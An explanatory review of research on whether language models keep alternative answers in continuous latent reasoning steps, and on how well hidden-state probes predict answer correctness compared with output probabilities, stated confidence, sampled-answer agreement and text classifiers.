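Suppose the embedding of Lyon is (5, 1) and that of Geneva is (0, 6). If the cities have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the next input is 0.6 × (5, 1) + 0.4 × (0, 6) = (3, 3), which is neither city's embedding. If the model preserves this mixture and then has to predict the city's country, it should give France a probability of about 0.6 and Switzerland about 0.4.

Researchers hope that such a vector can carry several lines of reasoning forward at once. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains, the developers of Coconut compared this to breadth-first search, which explores every branch of a tree one level at a time. Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with continuous thoughts can use this kind of search to determine whether a path connects two points in a graph. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models do anything similar.

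### Pretrained models settle on one component

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) first tested models not trained in latent reasoning. They ran Soft Thinking on mathematics problems with the reasoning model QwQ-32B and applied the logit lens at five depths. If the model kept the mixture of tokens from Soft Thinking, its readouts should have been more spread out than during ordinary written reasoning, but the entropy was nearly identical at every depth. Because the two runs could have produced different reasoning, the researchers also paused Soft Thinking every 50 steps and replaced only the current mixture with the plain embedding of its most probable token. The hidden states with and without this change had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The KL divergence between the two readouts fell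 to about 0.0001 in the middle layers.

Part of the reason is that the alternatives had little weight to begin with. The mixing weights had an average entropy of 0.18, about that of a 0.955 to 0.045 split, compared with 0.67 for the Lyon and Geneva mixture. When the weights were more even, they were often split between punctuation marks or prepositions rather than different solutions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore repeated the test with equal weights on the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens. The middle-layer states were still close to those for the top token alone.

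Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, blended words that lead to clearly different answers into a single input vector. For example, the vector was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and the prompt asked what colour it was. On average, red got 99.5 percent of the probability, whereas a model that preserved the blend would answer red half the time.

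To find out whether training causes this, Backour compared eight Qwen and Gemma models with untrained copies that had random weights. For mixtures of two words, Backour measured how far the hidden state lay along the line between the states the two words produce on their own. The score is 1 if the position exactly matches the mixing proportions and 0 if the state jumps from one word to the other at the halfway point. At the last layer, the score fell from 0.63 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.13 in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The untrained copies of the same two models scored 0.82 and 0.61. The architecture itself distorts mixtures somewhat, and training makes the distortion much worse.

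This comparison is more convincing than a similar one by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who found that the output entropy for equal mixtures stayed high in an untrained Pythia-1B and fell gradually over training. An untrained model makes spread-out predictions for any input, so its high entropy isn't evidence that it preserved a mixture.

Even a network that preserved mixtures perfectly up to its last layer would lose them over several steps. Suppose the plain word "Lyon" leads to France with probability 0.99, and "Geneva" leads to Switzerland with 0.99. A perfect 0.6 to 0.4 blend of the two final states blends the logits, and the softmax then gives France 0.71, not 0.60. If the model feeds that mixture back in and the next step has the same form, the leading option rises to 0.88 and then to 0.97. Backour describes the process for two options with

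$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{b_t + L_t\,u_t}{2}\right)$$

where $u$ is the difference between their weights, 0.2 at the start of the example. Each plain input gives some log-odds between the next two options. $L$ is half the difference between the two inputs' log-odds, and $b$ is their average. In the example $L$ is 4.6 and $b$ is 0. When $b$ is 0, a value of $L$ above 2 magnifies a small lead until one option dominates. Below 2, the weights drift towards equality, which also destroys information. If Lyon and Geneva led to France with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, $L$ would be only 0.4, and one step would turn a 0.60 lead for either city into 0.52. In text generated by Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, $L$ was mostly above 2.

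The accuracy results are consistent with this. In tests by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, QwQ-32B solved 97.1 percent of one set of math problems with ordinary reasoning and between 96.5 and 96.8 percent with Soft Thinking. With equal weights on three tokens, it solved 94.0 percent. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) likewise found that the basic version of Soft Thinking generally does worse than written reasoning.

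### Fine-tuned models may not need their latent steps

Coconut trains the model to produce useful vectors, so it should have a better chance of carrying alternatives from one step to the next. In its standard test, ProsQA, the model gets a list of facts such as "every dax is a wug" and must choose which of two categories an individual belongs to. Answering requires following a chain of facts past several dead ends. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models with Coconut, then removed all the latent steps and checked which of the two answers the model assigned a higher probability. GPT-2 got 99.0 percent right with or without the latent steps, and the largest drop in accuracy for any model was 1.0 percentage point.

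In readouts from GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning, the correct next category had the highest probability at the early steps, and the final answer overtook it only at the end. In the Coconut version, the final answer had the highest probability from the first latent step. The Coconut model seems to have learned to find the answer while reading the question and then copy it from step to step.

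Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, used a readout closer to the one in the original Coconut work and did find the search-like pattern. With each step, probability shifted towards the categories on the way to the answer. But a control model trained on the same schedule, with fixed placeholder tokens instead of the fed-back vectors, showed the same pattern. The pattern is therefore not evidence that feeding vectors back lets a model search several branches.

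Aswal and colleagues' arithmetic results show that fine-tuned models can depend heavily on latent steps without holding alternatives in them. Removing the steps cut Coconut's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.7 to 7.7 percent, but only from 98.0 to 97.8 percent on the graph task, where the states had looked like a search. For CODI, a method that trains latent steps to imitate a written solution, arithmetic accuracy fell from 41.8 to 25.6 percent. Few of the arithmetic steps showed more than one intermediate result at a time. An intermediate result isn't a rival answer, however, so this measure could have missed real competition between answers.

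### Two readouts that point to competition

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, looked for competing answers more directly. They took yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require combining several facts, and kept those that a Coconut or CODI model sometimes answered Yes and sometimes No. At each latent step they estimated the probability of each answer and used the smaller of the two as a superposition score. The score is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 0.5 when the two are equally likely.

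The result depended on how Li and colleagues read the hidden state. When they scored the two answers in the model's usual answer format, the superposition score was low from the first step, as if the model had already chosen. When they placed the hidden state in a separate prompt and read off the next-token probabilities, the score stayed much higher until it fell at the last step. They conclude that the states keep support for the other answer after the output has begun to favour one. However, a readout that extracts nothing from a state may also give Yes and No similar probabilities, and so a high score. The fall at the last step could mean that the model has discarded an alternative, or that only the last state is in a form the prompt can use. The study did not include an experiment that removed the support for the losing answer, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

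*Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026), from WeChat AI, raises the same problem in a much larger system. The researchers gave each token up to eight parallel copies, called streams, each with its own embedding table. Only the last stream learns to predict the next token, but later tokens can attend to the others. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight streams, the researchers applied the unembedding to every stream. An earlier stream's top token differed from the last stream's up to about 63 percent of the time. Several earlier streams had an average entropy above 3 bits, compared with 2.09 for the last. The researchers take this to mean that the earlier streams keep a broader set of candidates, which the last stream narrows.

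Their examples support a weaker conclusion. For "The capital of France is", most of the earlier streams favoured "a" or "is", and none of the top tokens was another city. These streams were never trained to produce predictions, so a spread-out readout may only mean that the unembedding doesn't suit them, as with the logit lens in early layers. When the streams of a smaller model had to share one set of stored attention information, average accuracy fell by about 0.8 points. This shows that the model uses the streams and that they contain useful information, but not that the information consists of alternatives.

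### Where alternatives do persist

The best evidence comes from small transformers that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. At the intermediate steps, the correct next item had the highest probability, but neighboring dead ends also had substantial probability. The model feeds the vector that gave these probabilities into its next step, so the alternatives reach that step in a way they can't when the model writes a word. Unlike the fine-tuned models, the two-layer model depended on its latent steps, getting 94.5 percent of questions right with them and 13.8 percent without them.

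Guessing between the two offered answers would score 50 percent, so a model that drops to 13.8 percent is probably doing something else. Training may explain the drop, because these models learned to use one latent step to name the first item on the path, two steps to name the second, and so on. With no latent steps, such a model may name an early item instead of the final answer. The removal test therefore shows that the model needs the vectors, but not that it needs the dead ends encoded in them.

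The dependence also weakens with depth. The researchers repeated the training three times at each depth, with these average accuracies (plus or minus one standard deviation):

| Layers | With latent steps | Without latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% ± 0.9 | 30.9% ± 8.4 |
| 4 | 96.9% ± 1.2 | 33.2% ± 25.0 |
| 8 | 83.4% ± 2.5 | 67.9% ± 5.5 |
| 12 | 71.7% ± 8.8 | 54.4% ± 23.4 |

In the 8- and 12-layer models, the final answer also appeared early in the readouts, without the intermediate items. This conflicts with the paper's claim that greater depth does not lead to shortcuts. A deep network can do more of the search in one pass, so less of it has to happen in the latent steps.

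In contrast, widening two-layer models raised their accuracy with latent steps from 67 percent with 128-dimensional vectors to 92 percent with 384 dimensions and 97 percent with 768. Making narrow models deeper did not compensate, as models with 64 dimensions or fewer reached only 68 percent even with 12 layers. A vector plausibly needs more dimensions to represent many open branches at once, and the graphs had about 28 points each.

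Alternatives have persisted most clearly in shallow, wide models that learned to reason in vectors from the start, on a task where several branches stay open and the training targets follow the path step by step. It is unclear which of these conditions matters most, because the fine-tuned models differed from the small ones in pretraining, vocabulary and training targets. The small models kept alternatives even after first learning to write out their reasoning, so practice at choosing words is not enough by itself to eliminate them.

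The step-by-step targets may be the hardest condition to meet on ordinary problems. *SuperThoughts* (2026) points out that written reasoning gives the model feedback on every token, while an unconstrained latent step gets no direct feedback on what it should encode. In a graph puzzle, the trainer knows which item comes next, but nobody has a list of the alternatives a model should keep open when it is asked about an obscure birthplace.

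## How well do hidden states predict whether the answer is right?

Checking whether a finished answer is right is much easier than listing the alternatives a model should have considered, so researchers can train a probe for correctness on almost any set of questions with known answers. It is harder to show that the probe predicts correctness better than signals available without reading the hidden states, such as the model's output probabilities or the agreement between several sampled answers.

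### From graded answers to a probability

To build a probe for questions about birthplaces, a researcher has the model answer a few thousand of them. The researcher grades each answer against a reference, either by matching strings or by asking another language model whether the two agree. The next step is to save the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token position for every answer, and to fit

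$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is right, $w$ has one weight for each number in the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting means choosing the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. This loss is largest for probes that are confident and mistaken. A state with thousands of numbers offers many ways to match the grades by accident, so researchers usually penalise large weights or compress the states first.

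Suppose each state has only two numbers, and fitting gives $w = (1, -0.5)$ and $b = -0.5$. A state of (2, 1) then has a score of 1, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of 0.73. A state of (0.5, 2) has a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27.

Researchers have to test the probe on questions they didn't use to train it. If the model answered each question four times and those answers were split between the training and test sets, the probe could identify a question and predict the grade its answers usually got. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that a mistake of this kind inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model. Researchers also try many layers, so they need a separate set of questions for choosing which one to use.

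### Before, during or after the answer

A probe can read the hidden state at the last token of the question, at the tokens of a chain of thought, or at the answer itself, and the position limits what it can predict. Before the model samples anything, the hidden state is the same for every answer it might give, so even the best possible probe can only estimate how often the model gets the question right.

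*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's capability, meaning its expected accuracy $\mu$ on a question, from the correctness of a single response. Suppose X was born in Lyon and the model answers "Lyon" in 60 percent of runs. Then $\mu$ is 0.6, and a probe that outputs 0.6 predicts the model's capability exactly. If single responses are scored 1 when right and 0 when wrong, the same probe is off by 0.4 when the model says Lyon and by 0.6 when it doesn't.

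The researchers measure both kinds of error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and target, and show how the two are related:

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{capability}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Brier}_{\text{response}}\big] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

In the example, the expected response score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The subtracted term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the capability score is 0. Some of an early probe's apparent error therefore comes from random sampling of the answer, which can't be predicted from the question. To distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, a probe has to read hidden states after the model has started answering.

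### The first versions

Both kinds of estimate go back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. To compute P(True), they sampled an answer from the model, showed it back to the model as a possible answer, and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "True" as the score. This is an output probability, but it comes from a further pass in which the model can process its own answer.

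P(IK), short for "I know", estimates the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, before it produces any answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the training target. They added a small output layer at the last token of the question and trained it together with the whole model, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe. With a 52-billion-parameter model, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 on a story-completion task.

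They also tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is. They gave the same trivia questions to two models with the same architecture but different training data, then compared P(IK) on the questions that only one model got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only model B could answer. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it could answer and 0.409 on those only model A could answer. Each model's average was higher on the questions it could answer, but only by about 0.06.

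Later work made the probes easier to train and more precise. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a question would have high semantic entropy. The training labels come from the model's own sampled answers, so nobody has to grade them. At test time, the probe needs one hidden state instead of a set of samples. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues studied long answers, where most tokens have little to do with the fact in question. A separate step extracts the short answer, such as "Lyon", from the text. The probe then reads the hidden state at the token before the short answer, its first token, its last token or the token after it.

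### Right answers that a model never gives

A probe that reads finished answers can also score answers the model did not produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used this to look for facts that a model encodes but fails to state. For a question $q$, they took all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and counted how often a score $S$ puts the right one higher:

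$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

$K$ is similar to AUROC computed within a single question, so a probe can't do well just by recognising hard questions. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its internal states gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities.

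The experiments tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and a language model graded them. The internal score came from a linear probe. The output-based scores were the answer's probability, its length-adjusted probability, and P(True). The probe had the highest $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and question type, on average 40 percent above the best output-based score. The lead was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. P(True) was always the best output-based score, so asking a model to check an answer can recover part of what it fails to say.

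One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and none of its 1,000 samples contained the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The two right and four wrong candidates form eight right-wrong pairs. The answer probability ranked the right candidate higher in three pairs, P(True) in five and the probe in all eight. Even so, the probe scored both right answers below 0.5, with 0.47 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.08 for "Volvo", which was only slightly above the 0.07 for "BMW Group".

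In 56 percent of all questions, none of the samples was right. The researchers added the reference answer to these by hand, and in 9 percent of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. For a list as short as the Volvo one, a random score would rank the right answer first one time in six, so single examples prove little. The consistent lead across all 12 combinations is better evidence.

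The result also concerns recognition, because the probe reads a state that the model computes after reading "Volvo Buses". The experiment therefore does not show that the name was among the candidates in the state before the answer. This limits the probe's practical value, since it can pick the right answer only if that answer has been supplied. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the right answer had always been included, but guaranteeing that requires already knowing the answer.

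### Probes against stated confidence

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe on a model's hidden states with the model's stated confidence. The main model has 8 billion parameters and was specially trained to forecast news events. It reads a question with some retrieved articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability. The probe uses the hidden states at layer 21 from late in the reasoning. It projects each token's state onto two small sets of learned directions, averages the products of these projections over the tokens, and applies a linear readout.

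On 3,020 forecasts, the probe's probabilities were better calibrated than the ones the model stated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044 against 0.093. The model was overconfident at high probabilities. Forecasts it put at about 93 percent came true 70 percent of the time, and those at 75 percent came true only 44 percent of the time. But the probe was no better at separating right from wrong forecasts, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758 for the stated probabilities.

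The calibration result partly reflects an uneven comparison. The researchers fitted the probe to thousands of graded forecasts but left the stated probabilities unadjusted. They could have used the same grades to remap those probabilities too. Yang and colleagues did this in their own tests, using isotonic regression, a standard method. For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, it lowered the Brier score of stated confidence from 0.246 to 0.166, still worse than a probe at 0.116. For the larger gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence improved from 0.120 to 0.081 and beat the probe's 0.103. The probe used less compute in every case, since it needs only the question and takes less computation than generating one token.

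The probe has a clearer advantage over stated confidence in two general-purpose models in the study by Sarfati and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.768 against 0.669 for stated confidence in GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.783 against 0.691 in GLM-4.5-Air. In some cases the reasoning contained the answer or a probability, which the probe could have picked up. Excluding those cases raised the gain from 0.092 to 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air but lowered it from 0.099 to 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an interval that includes zero. The probes did about equally well on all three models, but stated confidence was better in the model trained to forecast than in the other two.

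The gap between the probe and average token probability was largest on competition mathematics. A probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden state just before the final answer reached 0.894, while the average token probability of the whole response reached 0.752. In a version of the model trained to state calibrated confidence, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865. That version's stated confidence, after remapping, was slightly better calibrated than the probe (ECE of 0.125 versus 0.143).

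In forecasting, by contrast, reasoning added little to the signal. Probes that read the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter version answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67 percent of questions and stated nearly the same confidence. When a forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the candidates. The researchers attributed such confident errors to ignorance, but in tests by Gekhman and colleagues, a probe sometimes ranked a right answer first even though the model had never produced it.

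The early signal may simply reflect whether the articles point to an answer, which a person could often tell by reading them. The 8-billion-parameter model was right on 86 to 94 percent of questions whose articles mentioned the right answer and on 26 to 33 percent of the others, so a probe could do well by detecting only whether the articles point to an answer.

### What a reader of the text could predict

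The result of any probe test therefore depends on the baselines the probe is compared with. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes on the opening tokens of solutions to 1,500 mathematics problems, half of them easy and half hard. The probes' average AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The best baseline, which combined next-token entropy with the number of tokens read, reached 0.59 at eight tokens.

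Difficulty explains much of this lead. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1 percent of the easy problems and 32.1 percent of the hard ones, so knowing only which half a problem came from would give an AUROC of about 0.77. Within each half, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. Both are well above chance, but the probe may have detected finer differences in difficulty. It may also have predicted solution length, since David stopped every solution at 512 tokens, which left 566 of the 1,500 unfinished. Kirin shows that such a limit can greatly affect measured accuracy. On school mathematics problems, 60.6 percent of a model's answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With twice that limit, 94.2 percent of the answers that a program could read were correct.

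Kirin's own study compares its probe with the most thorough set of competing predictors. It uses Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The questions are small logic puzzles that give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. An audit found that 56 percent of the solutions had already stated the correct conclusion by that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. In the new test, the probe read only the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not yet stated an answer.

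| Predictor of the eventual grade | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reading the text | 0.552 |
| Word-frequency classifier reading the text | 0.641 |
| Length of the proof and of the prompt | 0.686 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa reading the text | 0.770 |

The hidden states seem to contain a lot of information that the log-probabilities lack, but none beyond what DeBERTa, a language model built for classifying text, provides. DeBERTa's result is less stable than the probe's. When Kirin graded each solution by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, DeBERTa's result fell to 0.523, while the probe's stayed at 0.777.

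Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and fixed the analysis in advance. This time the baseline combined the log-probabilities with simple facts about the puzzle, such as the number of rules. The baseline scored 0.681, the hidden states scored 0.683, and the two combined scored 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline has an interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it may be zero.

In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong solution to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74 percent of the time. Difficulty is the same within each pair, so the signal in the early states reflects more than how hard the puzzle is. But the word-frequency classifier reached 75 percent on the same pairs. The probe and the classifier were probably both detecting how soon a solution stated its answer. The wrong solution stated its answer sooner in most pairs, and the probe was right on 76 percent of those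 pairs but only 52 percent of the rest. On school mathematics problems and on a sister model, the probe's results on the same test were indistinguishable from chance.

Simple methods can also match probes on finished solutions. On 39 puzzles where the model's four solutions included both right and wrong ones, a probe picked a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only features such as length and whether the solution had a final-answer line picked a right one 35 times.

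The probe is still useful because it works without a second language model to read the text. But until someone has tried to predict the same grades from the visible text, an AUROC of 0.76 is weak evidence that the hidden states contain information the text lacks.

### What sampled answers already reveal

Agreement between sampled answers is usually a stronger competitor than token probabilities, at the price of running the model many times. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, tried to predict the outcome of the sampling from a single hidden state. They sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 training questions and used an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector $z$ that represents its meaning. A small network then learned to predict the distribution of these vectors from the state $h$ at the last token of the question,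 as a mixture of $K$ bell-shaped clusters:

$$q(z\mid h)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(h)\,\mathcal N\big(z;\mu_k(h),\sigma_k^2(h)\big)$$

The weights $\pi_k$, centres $\mu_k$ and widths $\sigma_k$ depend on the hidden state. The uncertainty score is $-\log\int q(z\mid h)^2\,dz$, which is low when the predicted answers lie close together. For three separate answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the corresponding sum of squares is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and the score is 0.78.

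They compared several ways of predicting errors, averaged over seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Samples when in use | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Correctness probe on the question | None | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic entropy probe | None | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Predicted spread of answers | None | 0.708 | 0.623 |
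| Measured spread of answer vectors | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |

On trivia, the network's predicted spread was slightly better at predicting whether an answer was right than the measured spread it had learned from. The researchers suggest that the network helps in cases where a model repeats the same wrong answer. The measured spread is then zero, but the network can still predict some spread because the question resembles others on which the answers varied. Both measures were less accurate than the simpler correctness probe, which needs graded answers for training.

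The predicted distribution distinguished a model's answer from an answer to a random other question with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99, but distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.62. On exam questions with four options, the option with the highest predicted density was right 29 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. So the state at the end of a question predicts roughly which region of meaning the answer will fall into, but contains little that this network could use to pick the right answer within that region.

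Hidden states might add information to sampling even if sampling took no compute. Liang and colleagues describe a chain from hidden state to token probabilities to meanings. The updates written by single attention heads and feed-forward steps come even earlier in that chain. Earlier stages contain at least as much information as later ones, although a small classifier may not be able to extract it.

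To measure the difference, the researchers started with a classifier that used the model's answer and 20 further samples, and added the other kinds of information one after another. The added features came from a single pass over the model's most likely answer. The AUROC for predicting correctness on two sets of factual questions was:

| Information available | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B base, TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B base, PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PopQA |
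|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled meanings | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.909 | 0.893 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.899 |
| Also hidden states | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.912 | 0.907 |
| Also single updates | 0.910 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.913 |

The scores mostly rise as each row adds features, but they fall in two places, for example from 0.965 to 0.960. Adding features can't remove information, so these drops must come from the fitting, and differences of about 0.005 deserve little weight. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, adding hidden states to the features in earlier rows raised the scores by 0.024 and 0.036. For the other two models, the gains were between 0.004 and 0.008. On multiple-choice exam questions, all the internal information together raised the scores by at most 0.011.

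These small differences show how much hidden states add once a system already has 20 samples, and a system that can generate only one answer has more to gain. They are also averages over easy and hard cases. Hidden states helped more when Liang and colleagues looked only at factual questions on which the model gave its answer a high probability. Agreement between samples is worst at catching errors on these questions.

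Kirin found a similar leftover signal in the logic puzzles. Once four solutions to a puzzle were complete, adding the early probe to a baseline that used their agreement, length and confidence did not measurably improve decisions about which solutions to trust. But among solutions that agreed with all the others, the probe still ranked correct ones above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69. Only 36 of those 1,855 solutions were wrong, which is probably why catching some of them made no visible difference overall.

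## What is a correctness probe reading?

A correctness probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong, but it can predict those marks from anything in the hidden state that usually accompanies a right answer. So a good score on new questions doesn't show that the probe detects correctness itself.

Three hypotheses fit the headline scores. The truth hypothesis is that the state encodes whether the answer is correct. The recall hypothesis is that it encodes whether the model has retrieved something it learned about the subject of the question. The concentration hypothesis is that it encodes how much of the model's probability falls on a single answer. Suppose X was born in Lyon but worked for decades in Geneva, so most text about X mentions Geneva. The table shows whether a probe should score the model's answer high or low under each hypothesis.

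| What the model does | Truth | Recall | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls Lyon and gives it 0.97 | High | High | High |
| Recalls Geneva and gives it 0.97 | Low | High | High |
| Doesn't recognise X and spreads its probability over many wrong cities | Low | Low | Low |
| Doesn't recognise X but gives Paris 0.97, as a default for French names | Low | Low | High |

The three hypotheses make the same predictions when the model knows the answer and when it has no idea, so a test set made up mostly of such cases can't distinguish between them. The Geneva mistake tests the truth hypothesis against the other two, and the Paris guess would distinguish recall from concentration.

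### Mistakes that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, collected mistakes like the Geneva one. In their example, a model has learned to associate Barack Obama strongly with Chicago. This helps it answer many questions about him, but it can also lead the model to say he was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu. But a model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston may answer "Portland" only because it is a plausible city.

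To sort errors into these two kinds, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name, so that less information about the person could reach the end of the prompt. They then compared the output distributions before and after, $p$ and $q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$JS(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

In an invented example, blocking the name changes the probabilities of two cities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, which is a divergence of 0.10. If the probabilities had started at 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence would be only 0.001. The threshold was the average divergence for right answers. An error above the threshold is an associated hallucination, because the model relied heavily on the name, and an error below it is an unassociated one.

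The test itself covered 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. For each kind of error, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 errors and 1,000 right answers and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two simple scores that don't use hidden states. The AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B were:

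| Score | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the name's state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Page views contain no information about whether a particular answer is right, but they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. Agreement among five sampled answers showed the same split, with scores of 0.84 and 0.62.

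The sorting method accounts for part of this gap. The researchers defined the two groups by how much the model relied on the name, so any detector sensitive to that reliance should do better on unassociated errors. But even the probes trained on associated errors separated them poorly from right answers, though a larger training set might have helped. The best probe's 0.69 is clearly above the 0.49 for answer probability, so the states contain some information about these errors that the probability lacks.

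Associated errors also resembled right answers on other measurements. In the middle layers, the hidden states at the name were about as long for associated errors as for right answers, and about 5 percent shorter for unassociated errors. By layer 25, the last-token states of different right answers had spread apart, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, and so had those of associated errors. Those of unassociated errors stayed closer together, at about 0.5, as expected if little information about each person had reached the last token. The output probabilities for unassociated errors were also less concentrated. Recall and concentration therefore occurred together in this experiment, so it is better evidence against the truth hypothesis than for either alternative.

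Training the model to decline questions gave a similar result. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA-3-8B declined 82 percent of new questions that had led to such errors, but only 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5 percent of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors instead, it declined only 33 percent of new questions that had led to associated errors.

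A similar gap appears when models answer from a supplied text. The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) caught 76 to 83 percent of the passages that had no basis in the text, but only 16 to 18 percent of those that contradicted it. Contradictions usually reuse the source's names and topics, which may make their hidden states resemble those of faithful sentences.

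### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

If hidden states encode recall, some part of the network should respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for this difference in two Gemma 2 models, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some directions were active almost only at the end of known names, and others almost only at the end of unknown ones. For example, one direction responded to "12 Angry Men" and another to the invented "20 Angry Men". These directions separated known from unknown names in all four categories, most clearly in the middle layers.

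Changing these directions changed the model's answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost every question about unknown entities and also declined to say where LeBron James was born. Removing the direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model invent a birth date for a fictitious player, Wilson Brown. These edits were about twice as long as the hidden state, so they are better evidence of what the directions can do than of how much they normally affect answers.

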